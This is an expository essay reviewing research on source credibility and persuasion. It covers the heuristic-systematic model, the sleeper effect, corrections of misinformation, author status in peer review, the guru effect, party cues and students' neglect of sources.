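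Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. Systematic processing means examining the arguments, while heuristic processing means applying a rule of thumb such as "experts can be trusted". People want to be accurate without wasting effort, so they think only until they feel confident enough. If a rule of thumb gives them that confidence, they stop there. In this model, people can also do both at once, so a rule of thumb about the source can influence how they read the arguments.

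Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested whether people rely less on the source when an issue affects them. They told students at the University of Missouri about a proposal to require students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The case for the exam contained either strong or weak arguments, and came from a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school.

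Students who might have to take the exam were influenced heavily by the quality of the arguments and little by the source, while students who would not be affected were influenced more by the source than by the arguments. So the same people might defer to the commission on one question and ignore its prestige on another, depending on how much they had at stake.

However, the source can still influence people when the stakes are high. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) asked students to evaluate a new telephone answering machine using a description from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or sales staff at Kmart, a discount chain. The description made the machine look clearly good, clearly bad or somewhere in between. Some students believed their opinions would help decide whether the machine went on sale, while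 others thought they would hardly count.

Students who thought their opinions hardly counted mostly followed the source. Those who thought their opinions mattered judged clearly good and clearly bad descriptions of the machine by their content. But when the description was ambiguous, the source affected even these careful readers, who had more favourable thoughts about the machine's features if they believed *Consumer Reports* had described them.

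In the earlier experiments of *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) showed students a videotaped argument on a medical topic, such as one against the widespread use of penicillin. They then replayed it in 12 short segments and asked the students to write down what they had thought during each one the first time. A trusted source produced about twice as many agreeing thoughts as a distrusted one.

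Half of the students had received a point-by-point rebuttal a few minutes before the argument. Those who heard the argument from the distrusted source used the rebuttal against it, but those who heard it from the trusted source produced hardly any more counterarguments than students who had never seen the rebuttal. The students may have partly reconstructed their thoughts afterwards to fit their conclusions. Even so, the results suggest that a trusted source can persuade people by making them less inclined to use objections they already have.

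### Whether the source is a shortcut or evidence

Both models treat reliance on the source mainly as a way to save effort. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that people who rely on the source are using it as evidence, like any other. Someone who reasons "she is a cardiologist, so she is probably right about this drug" is applying a general belief to a particular fact, and so is someone who reasons "the drug lowered blood pressure in a large trial, so it probably works". How much the fact should persuade either person depends on whether the general belief is true and whether the fact is relevant.

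Kruglanski and Thompson also object to how researchers had tested the two-route models. The usual experiment gave a short phrase about the source first and long arguments later. People who did not want to think would rely on the short, early information, whatever it was about. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long and complicated, it influenced people who cared about the topic more than people who did not. They also found that short, simple arguments could sway people who had little interest. These results suggest that people with low motivation rely on whatever is easy to process, which is often, but not always, information about the source.

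The Bayesian account also treats the source as evidence. Once people know an argument, knowing who made it tells them little more about whether the claim is true, so students who had studied the case for the exam had less to learn from the commission's endorsement. Petty and colleagues' result therefore doesn't settle whether relying on the source is a shortcut or a sensible use of evidence.

In a broader test, Kumkale and colleagues combined experiments that compared a credible source with a non-credible one and measured opinions at least twice, on average about two weeks apart. They sorted the experiments by whether participants were likely to have an opinion on the topic already and how much they probably knew about it. The table gives the credible source's advantage in standard deviations.

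| Participants | At once | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The source had the most influence on people who had nothing else to judge by. Among people who already had an opinion, knowledge made no clear difference, since the gap between 0.33 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance. Kumkale and colleagues think that people judge by the opinion they already have, however much they know.

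Personal relevance had almost no effect here, although it had a clear one in the exam experiment. Among people with a prior opinion, the source's effect was 0.33 for highly relevant topics and 0.31 for others. This weakens the claim that people generally disregard the source when they have something at stake. But the analysis does not include the exam experiment, which measured opinions only once. Kumkale and colleagues also had to infer from each study's topic how relevant it was to participants, which is much cruder than varying relevance within one experiment.

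The effect of the source also faded quickly. Among people with no prior opinion and little knowledge, it fell by 0.39 standard deviations, while the effect of messages with no named source fell by only 0.07. Kumkale and colleagues infer that people had used the source as a rule of thumb, because opinions based on careful thought tend to last longer. That inference is uncertain, because the effect would also fade for someone who had carefully weighed an expert's word as evidence but later stopped connecting the claim with the expert.

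Relying on a source's name is a shortcut in the sense that it takes little effort, but it isn't necessarily careless. People with no opinion and little knowledge have good reason to be guided by a credible source, and they are the people whom sources influence most. The effect would be more worrying if it were largest among people who could judge the arguments for themselves. The shortcut account does explain well why people who could judge the arguments sometimes don't make the effort.

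### How large the effects are

Pooling all the experiments, Kumkale and colleagues found that a credible source was more persuasive than a non-credible one by 0.42 standard deviations at first and by 0.23 later. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group. The person who received the message from the credible source would be more persuaded 62 per cent of the time straight after the message and 56 per cent of the time at the later test. If the source made no difference, both figures would be 50 per cent.

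An older, widely used estimate is higher. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that the source explained an average of 9 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and 16 per cent when researchers compared an expert with a non-expert. On the same scale, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations is about 4 per cent.

Part of the gap probably arises because the average of 9 per cent covers only studies that reported significant findings. In an experiment with 30 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups has to be at least 0.52 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.42 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it, and the average will exclude the nonsignificant results that would have brought it down.

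Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, combined 85 studies with 37,616 participants to find out what makes people regard information as credible. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, perceived credibility correlated with the quality of the arguments (0.47), the credibility of the source (0.42), the fluency of the text (0.33) and the source's expertise (0.26). It had no significant relationship with people's knowledge of the topic.

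These figures cannot establish that people give the argument slightly more weight than the source, because many of the studies are surveys in which the same person rates the source, the argument and the information. Someone who finds an article convincing may then think better of its author, so the correlation reflects influence in both directions. Ou and Ho found that the correlations for argument quality, source credibility, fluency and expertise were all stronger in surveys than in experiments. Their outcome measure also differs from Hovland and Weiss's, because a person can find an article credible without changing her mind.

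The effects are also modest on social media. Across 18 experiments with 14,188 participants, adding a cue about the source or other users' reactions raised a post's perceived credibility by 0.307 standard deviations. Source cues, such as a label showing that an expert or official body wrote the post, raised it by 0.41, compared with 0.19 for cues such as likes and shares. The effects were smaller in more recent experiments, perhaps because users have learned how easy it is to buy likes.

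The effect of a source depends on which sources researchers compare, so no average can measure how much the source matters in general. Oppenheimer and *Pravda* were about as far apart in standing as two sources could be in the United States in 1951. The difference would probably be much smaller between two newspapers of similar standing. Experimenters can also make arguments as strong or as weak as they like, so an experiment that finds a larger effect for arguments than for sources may only have varied the arguments more.

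### When a credible source fails to persuade

In *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, Andrews, Walter and Atad (2025) question how useful the concept still is, citing the political polarisation of science and experts' loss of authority. They ran two experiments, one with 474 people judging an expert and one with 411 judging a non-expert, and varied whether participants first learned the source's qualifications or its position on a scientific topic.

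The order in which people learn a source's qualifications and position matters because the position can affect how they see the qualifications. Someone who learns that a woman is a climate scientist, and then that she wants a tax on petrol, has already formed an opinion of her before hearing something he dislikes. If he hears about the tax first, he may judge her qualifications by it. Her credibility then depends partly on whether he agrees with her, so it cannot fully explain why he agrees. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the idea that credible sources can communicate effectively about topics involving people's values oversimplifies when and how credibility matters.

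That is a reason to measure credibility more carefully, but not to drop it. A listener can accept that the scientist is right about what petrol does to the climate and still oppose the tax because he thinks it is unfair to people in the countryside. Her credibility has had all the effect it should, since her expertise is in the climate and doesn't make her a better judge of fairness.

A source's credibility may not affect persuasion on less partisan issues either. *When Do Sources Persuade?* unexpectedly found no evidence that credibility affected how persuasive opinion articles were on one such issue. It did find signs that the effects of sources varied with people's party and how much they already trusted the media. The source may matter less when an opinion article sets out arguments that readers can assess, as the two-route models would suggest.

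### The sleeper effect

The four-week results at Yale appeared to confirm an earlier finding from the Second World War. Hovland and two colleagues had measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after they saw an army propaganda film, and on some questions the film had a larger effect after nine weeks. They called this the sleeper effect. One of their explanations was that soldiers at first discounted the film because they suspected the motives behind it, but later remembered its claims and forgot their source.

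Later researchers used the name "sleeper effect" for two patterns. In an absolute sleeper effect, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. In a relative sleeper effect, it loses less influence than the same message from a credible source. Only an absolute effect means that people come to believe something they had earlier rejected. A relative effect can occur simply because trusted sources persuade more people at first and so have more influence to lose.

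Gillig and Greenwald tried to use the sleeper effect in their research and could not produce it. About three quarters of the recent social psychology textbooks on their shelves described it as established, but they found no laboratory study that had shown a statistically reliable rise in persuasion by a distrusted source. At Yale, for example, the rise of 7.4 percentage points for distrusted authors amounted to a net nine articles out of 122. The significant results came from comparing the distrusted source with a trusted one, whose influence had clearly fallen.

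Gillig and Greenwald's own seven experiments used arguments against penicillin and routine medical check-ups and in favour of large doses of vitamin C. The distrusted source was first a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In later experiments, students were instead told that the content was not necessarily factual. After 10 to 14 days, the opinions of students who had heard the distrusted source had barely changed. With 656 students in total, the researchers had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. The trusted source did lose influence, but only among students who had not received a rebuttal beforehand. Gillig and Greenwald wrote that they did not know where the sleeper effect could be found, if it existed.

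In one experiment, an argument for vitamin C backfired, leaving students less favourable to the vitamin than others who had heard no argument. Their opinions then rose, but stayed below those of the comparison group. A rise like this doesn't show that the message is gaining force, because people may only be returning to what they thought before.

### Conditions that produce it

Four years later, Charles Gruder and colleagues did produce an absolute sleeper effect, and Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 17 experiments to find out why. In the first four, participants learned before reading an advertisement that it came from a manufacturer, and no sleeper effect appeared. When the researchers put the discrediting information after the message, the effect appeared in some experiments but not when they repeated them.

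In the procedure they eventually identified, participants had to pick out the important arguments as they read, receive the discrediting information only after the message, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the communicator was. In the final experiment, which repeated Gruder's, students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined the main point of each paragraph. A note from the editor then told them that a new study had shown the article's conclusion to be false.

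Immediately afterwards, these students' opinions were close to those of students who had not read the article. Six weeks later, an interviewer phoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated survey, and they had become more opposed to the four-day week. Students who had seen the editor's note before the article had not. Only 8.4 per cent of those who had received the note correctly recalled what it said.

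Hovland and Weiss explained the effect by dissociation, the gradual weakening of the link between a message and its source in memory. Pratkanis and colleagues prefer differential decay, in which the message and the warning act as two opposing communications that people never properly combine. Both lose influence over time, but the warning loses it faster. For example, suppose the article shifts opinion by 10 points, and its influence halves every six weeks. The editor's note shifts opinion by 10 points in the other direction, and its influence halves every two weeks.

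| Weeks since reading | Effect of the article | Effect of the note | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 7.9 | −5.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5.0 | −1.3 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The article never becomes more influential than it was on the first day. Its influence only seems to grow because the note had been offsetting it. The example also shows why researchers can easily miss the effect, which is always smaller than the article's original influence, depends on the note almost exactly cancelling the article at the start, and disappears again if they wait too long. One of the computerised experiments showed this rise and fall within a single session.

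Differential decay explains better than dissociation why the order matters. Readers who receive the warning first can argue with the message as they read it, so the message makes less of an impression and they are more likely to remember the two together. If the link between message and warning weakened with time, as dissociation holds, the order should make little difference. Kelman and Hovland's reminders fit both explanations, because reminding people of the source could restore the link or deliver the warning again.

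The editor's note said that the conclusion was false, so it corrected the content rather than discrediting the author. The strongest result in these experiments therefore shows that people can lose track of a warning, but is only indirect evidence that they lose track of a disreputable source. The computerised experiments used untrustworthy sources, on a wide range of topics, but their sleeper effects were weak. Gruder and colleagues also failed to produce the effect with an article on traffic law, so the article about the four-day week may have been unusually suited to producing it.

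*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available studies and found support for most of these conditions. People who had received discrediting information became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and that information had a strong initial effect on them. The increase was larger when the discrediting information came after the message, and when people were more able or motivated to think about what they read.

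Careful readers are therefore more vulnerable to the sleeper effect than careless ones. Someone who studies an article and then learns that its author invented the figures can still reconstruct the case weeks later, when she has forgotten the warning, while someone who only skimmed it will remember little. This is harmless if the careful reader could check the arguments herself, because the author's dishonesty would not have affected them. But if the arguments depended on the figures, she comes to believe a claim she had good reason to reject, without having learned anything new in its favour.

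### Retracting a claim and discrediting its source

The editor's note is one of many kinds of message meant to undo the effect of an earlier one. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for the tendency to keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. This can happen even when people remember the correction and accept it. Researchers typically study the effect by giving participants an invented news report, later correcting one of its details, and then asking questions that participants could answer using that detail. For example, participants might read that stored paint caused a warehouse fire, and later that there was no paint. When asked why there was so much smoke, some still mention paint.

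In two experiments, Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can You Believe It?*, found that how well a retraction worked depended on the source's trustworthiness but not on the source's expertise. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect. By contrast, Wilson and Sherrell found that expertise increases a source's persuasiveness more than any other quality.

This may be because a retraction makes people question the source's motives. When a company denies that its product caused an accident, people may accept that it knows what happened but doubt that it would admit the truth. Expertise does little to resolve that doubt. Trustworthiness did not fully remove the original claim's influence, however, and participants still relied on the claim substantially even after retractions they rated as highly credible.

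Another way to counter a false claim is to discredit its source. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't Believe Them!*, again with invented events. In their first experiment, telling participants that the person who made a false claim had a conflict of interest reduced their reliance on the claim. Correcting the claim itself reduced it more, and doing both worked best. In a second experiment, discrediting the source worked for both individuals and media outlets, though pointing to a poor record of accuracy was less effective against outlets than against individuals.

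It makes sense that a correction should work better, since a biased source can still be right. But someone has to investigate the claim first, which can take days or be impossible. Revealing that a source was paid can be much quicker, and also gives people a reason to doubt whatever the source says next.

Discrediting a source after people have heard its message also creates one of the conditions for a sleeper effect. A reader who gives up a belief after learning that the author was paid may drift back towards it if she remembers the argument better than the payment. Kelman and Hovland's experiment suggests that reminding her of the source when she is about to use the claim could help prevent this. For example, if a doctor has warned a patient that a supplement's maker funded the glowing article she read, it would help to mention the funding again when she asks whether to buy the supplement.

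## Status and group membership as substitutes for reliability

A patient who learns that a supplement's maker paid for an article has direct evidence about whether to trust its author. Readers usually know something less specific, such as that the author is famous or supports their political party, and they judge her claims by that.

Status is how highly other people regard someone. It is broader than reputation, since people can admire a Nobel laureate without knowing how often he is right. Shared group membership means that the source and the listener belong to the same party, religion, profession or other group. People mostly use status as a substitute for expertise, and shared membership as a substitute for trustworthiness. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people who cannot assess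 a claim directly may treat a similar worldview as a sign that the source is benevolent and reliable.

Status tracks reliability when the people who grant it can tell good work from bad, and when the claim is in the field where the source earned that status. A surgeon whom other surgeons choose for their own operations is probably good at surgery. But in 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect. The extra credit makes the eminent scientist more eminent, so early luck can later be mistaken for a long record of better research.

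Shared membership is a sign of trustworthiness when it gives people the same interest in knowing the truth. Two members of a trade union both want to know whether a pay offer is fair, so neither has much reason to mislead the other. But sharing that interest doesn't mean they know what the company can afford, and it gives them both a motive to believe the company can afford more.

### One manuscript under different names

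Academic peer review is a good place to measure the effect of status, because reviewers are experts and have the whole text in front of them. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by two real co-authors at the same institute. One, Vernon Smith, had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. The other, Sabiou Inoua, was at the start of his career and had 42 citations.

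The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in a report. Depending on their group, the researchers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, because the author's name could not have affected their decision to take part. The table gives their recommendations as percentages.

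| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| None | 48.2 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Smith | 22.5 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 20.6 |

Smith's name cut the rejection rate by more than half, and Inoua's raised it by about a third. These recommendations matter to authors because the journal had recently published 93 per cent of the manuscripts it sent back for revision after the first round.

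Other groups saw the name in the invitation. Among researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review a paper by Smith, 30.7 per cent a paper with no name and 28.5 per cent a paper by Inoua. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Reviewers who knew Inoua's name when they agreed to review his paper were milder than those who saw it only on the manuscript. In their reports, his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. So where journals name the author in the invitation, the penalty for being unknown may be smaller than the table suggests, while the bonus for being famous remains.

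The experiment used a single manuscript, and few authors are as eminent as Smith. The paper was also borderline when judged without an author's name, so adding a name could easily affect the verdict.

### Reviewers who could see the names and reviewers who could not

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, covered far more papers and more ordinary differences in status. They randomly divided the reviewers for WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, into two pools, only one of which could see the authors' names and institutions. They assigned each of 500 submissions to two reviewers from each pool.

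They estimated each paper's quality from the scores of reviewers who did not see authors' names, then examined whether the reviewers who did see names favoured some authors more than quality would explain. Having a famous author, defined as one with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference, multiplied a paper's odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63. Having an author at one of the top 50 universities multiplied them by 1.58, and having one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook by 2.10. If a reviewer would recommend an ordinary author's paper 25 per cent of the time, she would recommend an equally good paper by a famous author 35 per cent of the time, and one from Google 41 per cent.

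Seeing names changed which authors reviewers were generous to, but the average score was about the same in both pools. Reviewers who saw names also volunteered for about a fifth fewer papers, and tended to choose those from top universities and companies.

Some of this apparent favouritism could be unreal. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that the anonymous scores are a noisy measure of quality. The scores of two anonymous reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors tend to write better papers, this noise can look like bias.

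Suppose that 60 per cent of famous authors' papers are good, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else's, and that every reviewer approves 70 per cent of good papers and 30 per cent of bad ones, whoever wrote them. Among the papers approved by one reviewer who cannot see the names, 78 per cent of those by famous authors are good, but only 50 per cent of the rest. If a second reviewer, who can see the names but ignores them, judges these approved papers, he or she will approve 61 per cent of the famous authors' papers and 50 per cent of the others. The odds of the second approval differ by a factor of 1.57, almost exactly what Tomkins and colleagues found for top universities, although neither reviewer is biased.

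Stelmakh and colleagues show that, under plausible conditions, the WSDM test could at least half the time report a bias that does not exist, when it should do so at most 5 per cent of the time. They do not say that this happened at WSDM. Their objection doesn't apply to Huber and colleagues' experiment, because every reviewer read the same manuscript, so its quality could not vary with the author's name. That makes the experiment better evidence that status sways reviewers, but the size of the effect at an ordinary conference remains uncertain.

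An older and more notorious experiment provides weaker evidence than either. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published psychology papers, gave them invented authors at obscure institutions and sent them back to the journals that had printed them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. They rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, and reviewers are so inconsistent that they might have rejected many of the papers the second time anyway. When the machine learning conference NIPS put some submissions through two parallel reviews, the results implied that a fresh committee would have accepted only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers already accepted.

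### Whether an author's record is evidence

Reviewers can defend their use of names. They read the whole argument, but they did not watch the authors collect the data, and they rarely rerun the calculations. Like the patient who had to take two steps of a technical case on trust, they can use the author's record as some evidence about the parts they cannot check. Merton himself held, according to *Factors affecting time to publication in information science*, that past judgements of eminent scientists' work are already evidence of its average quality. Tomkins and colleagues also allow that reviewers who know the authors' identities may make better judgements overall.

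The size of the difference between Smith and Inoua does not refute this defence. A reviewer has to recommend something, and when a manuscript is borderline, a little extra evidence can change many recommendations.

A better objection is that Huber and colleagues' reviewers also rated the paper higher under Smith's name on all six of the other questions they answered, including whether its organisation, figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could see those features for themselves, so the author's record gave them no further information about them. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises ratings of their particular qualities.

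An author's record can be counted too many times even when reviewers don't have this bias. Suppose Smith's record justifies tripling the odds that his paper is sound. If two reviewers each allow for his record in their reports, and the editor combines the reports and allows for it again, she multiplies the odds by 27. She would do better to get reports on the text alone and account for his record once herself.

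Judging papers by their authors' records also makes those records less informative in future. If Smith's name helps a mediocre paper into print, that paper adds to the record that helps his next one, while an equally good paper by Inoua goes unpublished and adds nothing to Inoua's record. Relying on the record is therefore easier to defend in a single decision than as a policy for a whole field.

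### Obscurity as a sign of depth

Status can also affect how readers judge writing they do not understand. Sperber (2010) observes in *The Guru Effect* that people normally regard obscure writing as a fault, but when the author is an intellectual guru, they often take their own failure to understand as a sign of depth.

Readers can mistake obscurity for depth through steps that are each reasonable. They assume that an author they respect has something worthwhile to say. If a stranger writes a sentence that makes no sense to them, they conclude that he is confused, but if a celebrated philosopher writes it, they think it more likely that the meaning is beyond them. They then infer that a thought beyond an intelligent reader must be deep.

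Obscurity also protects the guru from the loss of trust that usually follows an improbable claim. Readers cannot tell how probable a claim is if they don't know what it means.

Sperber argues that in a large enough population, this can produce runaway overappreciation. Each reader hears that others find the author profound and takes their admiration as further evidence, though they may have understood no more than she did. Their agreement adds as little evidence as that of the four doctors who only repeated a colleague's opinion.

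Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two passages of impressive-sounding nonsense, one attributed to a scientist in front of a chalkboard and the other to a spiritual guru against a background of stars. Participants rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and it received the higher rating in every country. Seventy-six per cent rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's.

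Even religious participants tended to find the scientist more credible than the guru, though the researchers had expected very religious people to prefer the guru. The gap was smaller among religious participants, mainly because they gave the guru more credit. Similarly, in survey data from 143 countries, people in 140 trusted scientists more than traditional healers on average.

The typical rating was exactly the midpoint, which many people probably chose because they had no idea what to think and nothing depended on their answers. The ratings therefore don't show that three quarters of people will believe any nonsense from a scientist. Hoogeveen and colleagues add that giving a scientist the benefit of the doubt can be sensible. Scientists have often been right about things that sound absurd at first, such as the idea that injecting someone with a virus can prevent disease.

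In the experiment, nobody rated the same nonsense without a source, so the scientist may have raised its credibility or the guru may have lowered it. Hoogeveen and colleagues do cite another study in which adding a famous name, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, made nonsense seem more profound than it did without an author. The experiment also did not compare obscure statements with clear ones, so its results show that people are lenient towards a scientist they cannot understand, but not that the obscurity itself impresses them.

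### Party cues and arguments

Scientists have high status almost everywhere, whereas a politician's endorsement attracts some people and repels others. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which liberal and conservative American students evaluated a welfare policy that was either generous or harsh. When they weren't told where the parties stood, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. When they were told, they mostly followed their own party, so liberals supported a harsh policy if Democrats did, and conservatives supported a generous one if Republicans did.

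The students denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought other people, especially their opponents, were open to party influence. Cohen also found that a party's endorsement changed what students assumed about the policy's effects and which moral values they associated with it. So they may have felt they were judging the content, while the party's name was affecting how they understood it.

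Twenty years later, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand reached a more encouraging result. They tested 4,531 American partisans on 24 real policy issues, using messages that contained arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments changed people's views about as much when participants learned that their leader disagreed as when they weren't told his position.

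These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 out of 100, an argument raises it by 4 points, and the leader's opposition lowers it by 8. People who encounter both end up at 46. The leader's opposition has the larger effect, but the argument still adds its 4 points. Tappin and colleagues were asking whether the cue reduces the argument's effect, not which of the two effects is larger.

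Some conflict remains, because the content of Cohen's policies mattered to students who had no party cue and hardly mattered to those who had one. This is most likely because Cohen varied the details of a policy, while Tappin and colleagues varied the arguments for it. A student who reads that a programme pays high benefits may use this detail mainly to work out whether her side would support the policy, and she no longer needs it once she knows what her party thinks. An argument can give her a reason she had never considered, and she can't tell what is wrong with that reason just from knowing that her leader opposes the policy.

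Cohen's policies were also invented, so students had to fill many gaps by guessing what their party would endorse, whereas people already know something about real controversies. His results are therefore a better guide to how partisans react to an unfamiliar proposal. The later experiment, which had a larger sample and covered a wider range of issues, is more useful for judging whether they will listen to the other side's case.

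A voter who shares her party's aims and has no time to study welfare policy can reasonably treat the party's endorsement of a proposal as evidence that it serves those aims. The endorsement is much weaker evidence on factual questions, such as how many families the proposal would affect.

### When similarity to the source matters

Many readers prefer news outlets that share their politics. Five experiments published in 2024, with 20,477 participants in total, examined how social information affects belief in misleading headlines, and two of them dealt with political similarity.

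In the larger study, people saw headlines either with the name of a real American outlet, such as CNN or Fox News, or with the source blurred out. On a seven-point scale, they rated the believability of misleading headlines at 3.65 when the outlet shared their politics, 3.38 when it did not, and 3.40 when they could not see the source. Seeing an outlet that shared their politics made the headlines slightly more believable than seeing no source, but seeing one that did not made no difference. People may have trusted the outlets they agreed with because of past experience with them rather than because of the outlets' politics.

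In the other experiment, the researchers removed that possibility by inventing the outlet. They told 790 American liberals and conservatives which way it leaned politically, and whether it was known for accuracy or for stories with little basis in fact. When the outlet had a good record, participants who shared its politics rated misleading headlines 0.75 points higher than those who didn't. When it had a bad record, the difference was only 0.23 points and could have been due to chance. A good record raised ratings by about 1.5 points on average, more than shared politics did.

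Shared politics therefore gave an outlet an extra advantage once these readers believed it was reliable, but it did not replace reliability. However, participants had seen a short description and a large meter showing exactly how credible the outlet was. Outside the laboratory, people may think an outlet is accurate because it agrees with them, as Ann and Ben did with their newspapers.

### What anonymous review gains and loses

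Some evidence suggests that hiding authors' names from reviewers reduces bias. A three-year randomised trial by the British Ecological Society found less reviewer bias when authors were anonymous, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial*. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers wrote a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. The study adjusted for each conference's size, age and reputation, but the conferences had chosen their own review systems and may have differed in other ways.

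Anonymous review helps some disadvantaged groups but not others. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) summarises a field study by Tim Pleskac and colleagues of a conference on judgement and decision making. Hiding names narrowed the gap in scores for submissions whose first author was Asian, but it slightly lowered the scores of women and of people early in their careers. It made little difference to the reliability or validity of the reviews. Variation between reviewers had by far the largest effect, so Pleskac suggested choosing among the best submissions partly by lottery. In an earlier experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank found that authors at middle-ranking institutions, foreign authors and those outside universities did better when reviewers knew who they were.

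Hiding names also makes more work for organisers and makes conflicts of interest harder to spot, as Tomkins and Heavlin (2017) mention in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*. A reviewer who doesn't know that a paper is by her former student cannot step aside. At WSDM, 59 of the 121 reviewers who saw names declared a conflict, compared with 47 of the 121 who didn't see them, though a gap this size could be due to chance.

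Anonymity is often incomplete, because many authors post their papers online before submitting them and specialists may recognise a long-running project. Tomkins and colleagues describe a computer program that could identify who wrote 40 to 50 per cent of anonymous papers, and 80 per cent when the author was very prolific. The American Economic Association gave up anonymous review in 2011, partly because it was hard to maintain. Yet human reviewers often guess wrongly, and Huber and colleagues note that an anonymous manuscript at least lets a reviewer choose not to find out who wrote it.

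The remaining drawback of hiding names is that reviewers can't use an author's record to judge the parts of a paper they can't check. This may matter more if polished writing stops being a useful sign of who wrote it. Editors can recover some of this information by hiding names only at first. WSDM did this with the half of its reviewers who weren't shown names, telling them who the authors were after they had submitted their scores. These reviewers then changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had known the names all along changed 32, again a difference that could be due to chance. Once reviewers see the name, they can still declare a conflict or raise a concern about the author's past work, and the editor can compare their opinions from before and after.

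## Training readers to check sources, and labelling publishers

Editors hide authors' names because reviewers can give them too much weight, but many ordinary readers overlook the name of the author or publisher, even though it is usually near the top of the page. Educators have tried to train readers to look into sources, while technology companies have tried to put information about publishers where readers will notice it.

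### Historians and students with the same documents

Sam Wineburg, an educational psychologist, gave eight historians and eight high-school students the same documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began in 1775. The documents included eyewitness accounts, newspaper articles, a school textbook passage and an extract from a novel. *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) describes what the readers said as they thought aloud and how much they trusted each document.

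The historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98 per cent of the time, while the students did so 31 per cent of the time. The two groups also disagreed about the textbook. The historians trusted it less than any other document, even the novel, partly because it describes the colonists as standing their ground, which neither the British nor the American accounts support. One student with perfect grades trusted it most, because it was "just reporting the facts".

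Knowledge of the period doesn't explain the difference. Two students answered more factual questions about the Revolution correctly than one of the historians. A medievalist who got only a third of those questions right still noticed that a letter from the colonists blamed the government while professing loyalty to the king. Wineburg concludes that the students read the texts for information, while the historians treated them as things people had written for a purpose. The gap between the groups is very large, though the percentages are rough because each group had only eight people.

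Readers who try to work out an author's character can infer too much from one word and then judge the text by that inference. Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, wrote in his diary that the British commander believed "the peasants began". One historian took "peasants" as a sign that Stiles looked down on his countrymen. Wineburg points out that in 1775 the word could be an insult but could also simply mean people who worked the land.

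### What sends a reader to the source

Later studies of secondary and university students found similar neglect of sources. *Who Said That?* (Bråten, Salmerón and Strømsø, 2016) summarises them as showing that students disregard information about the source more often than not. Psychologists have therefore asked what makes readers pay attention to it.

Contradictions can prompt readers to pay attention to sources. If a news report quotes one witness who says a bridge was open and another who says it was closed, a reader can't combine the two claims into a single account of what happened, but she can make sense of the report by remembering who said which. Jason Braasch and colleagues tested this with short news reports that each contained two claims. Readers paid more attention to the sources, and remembered them better, when the claims conflicted.

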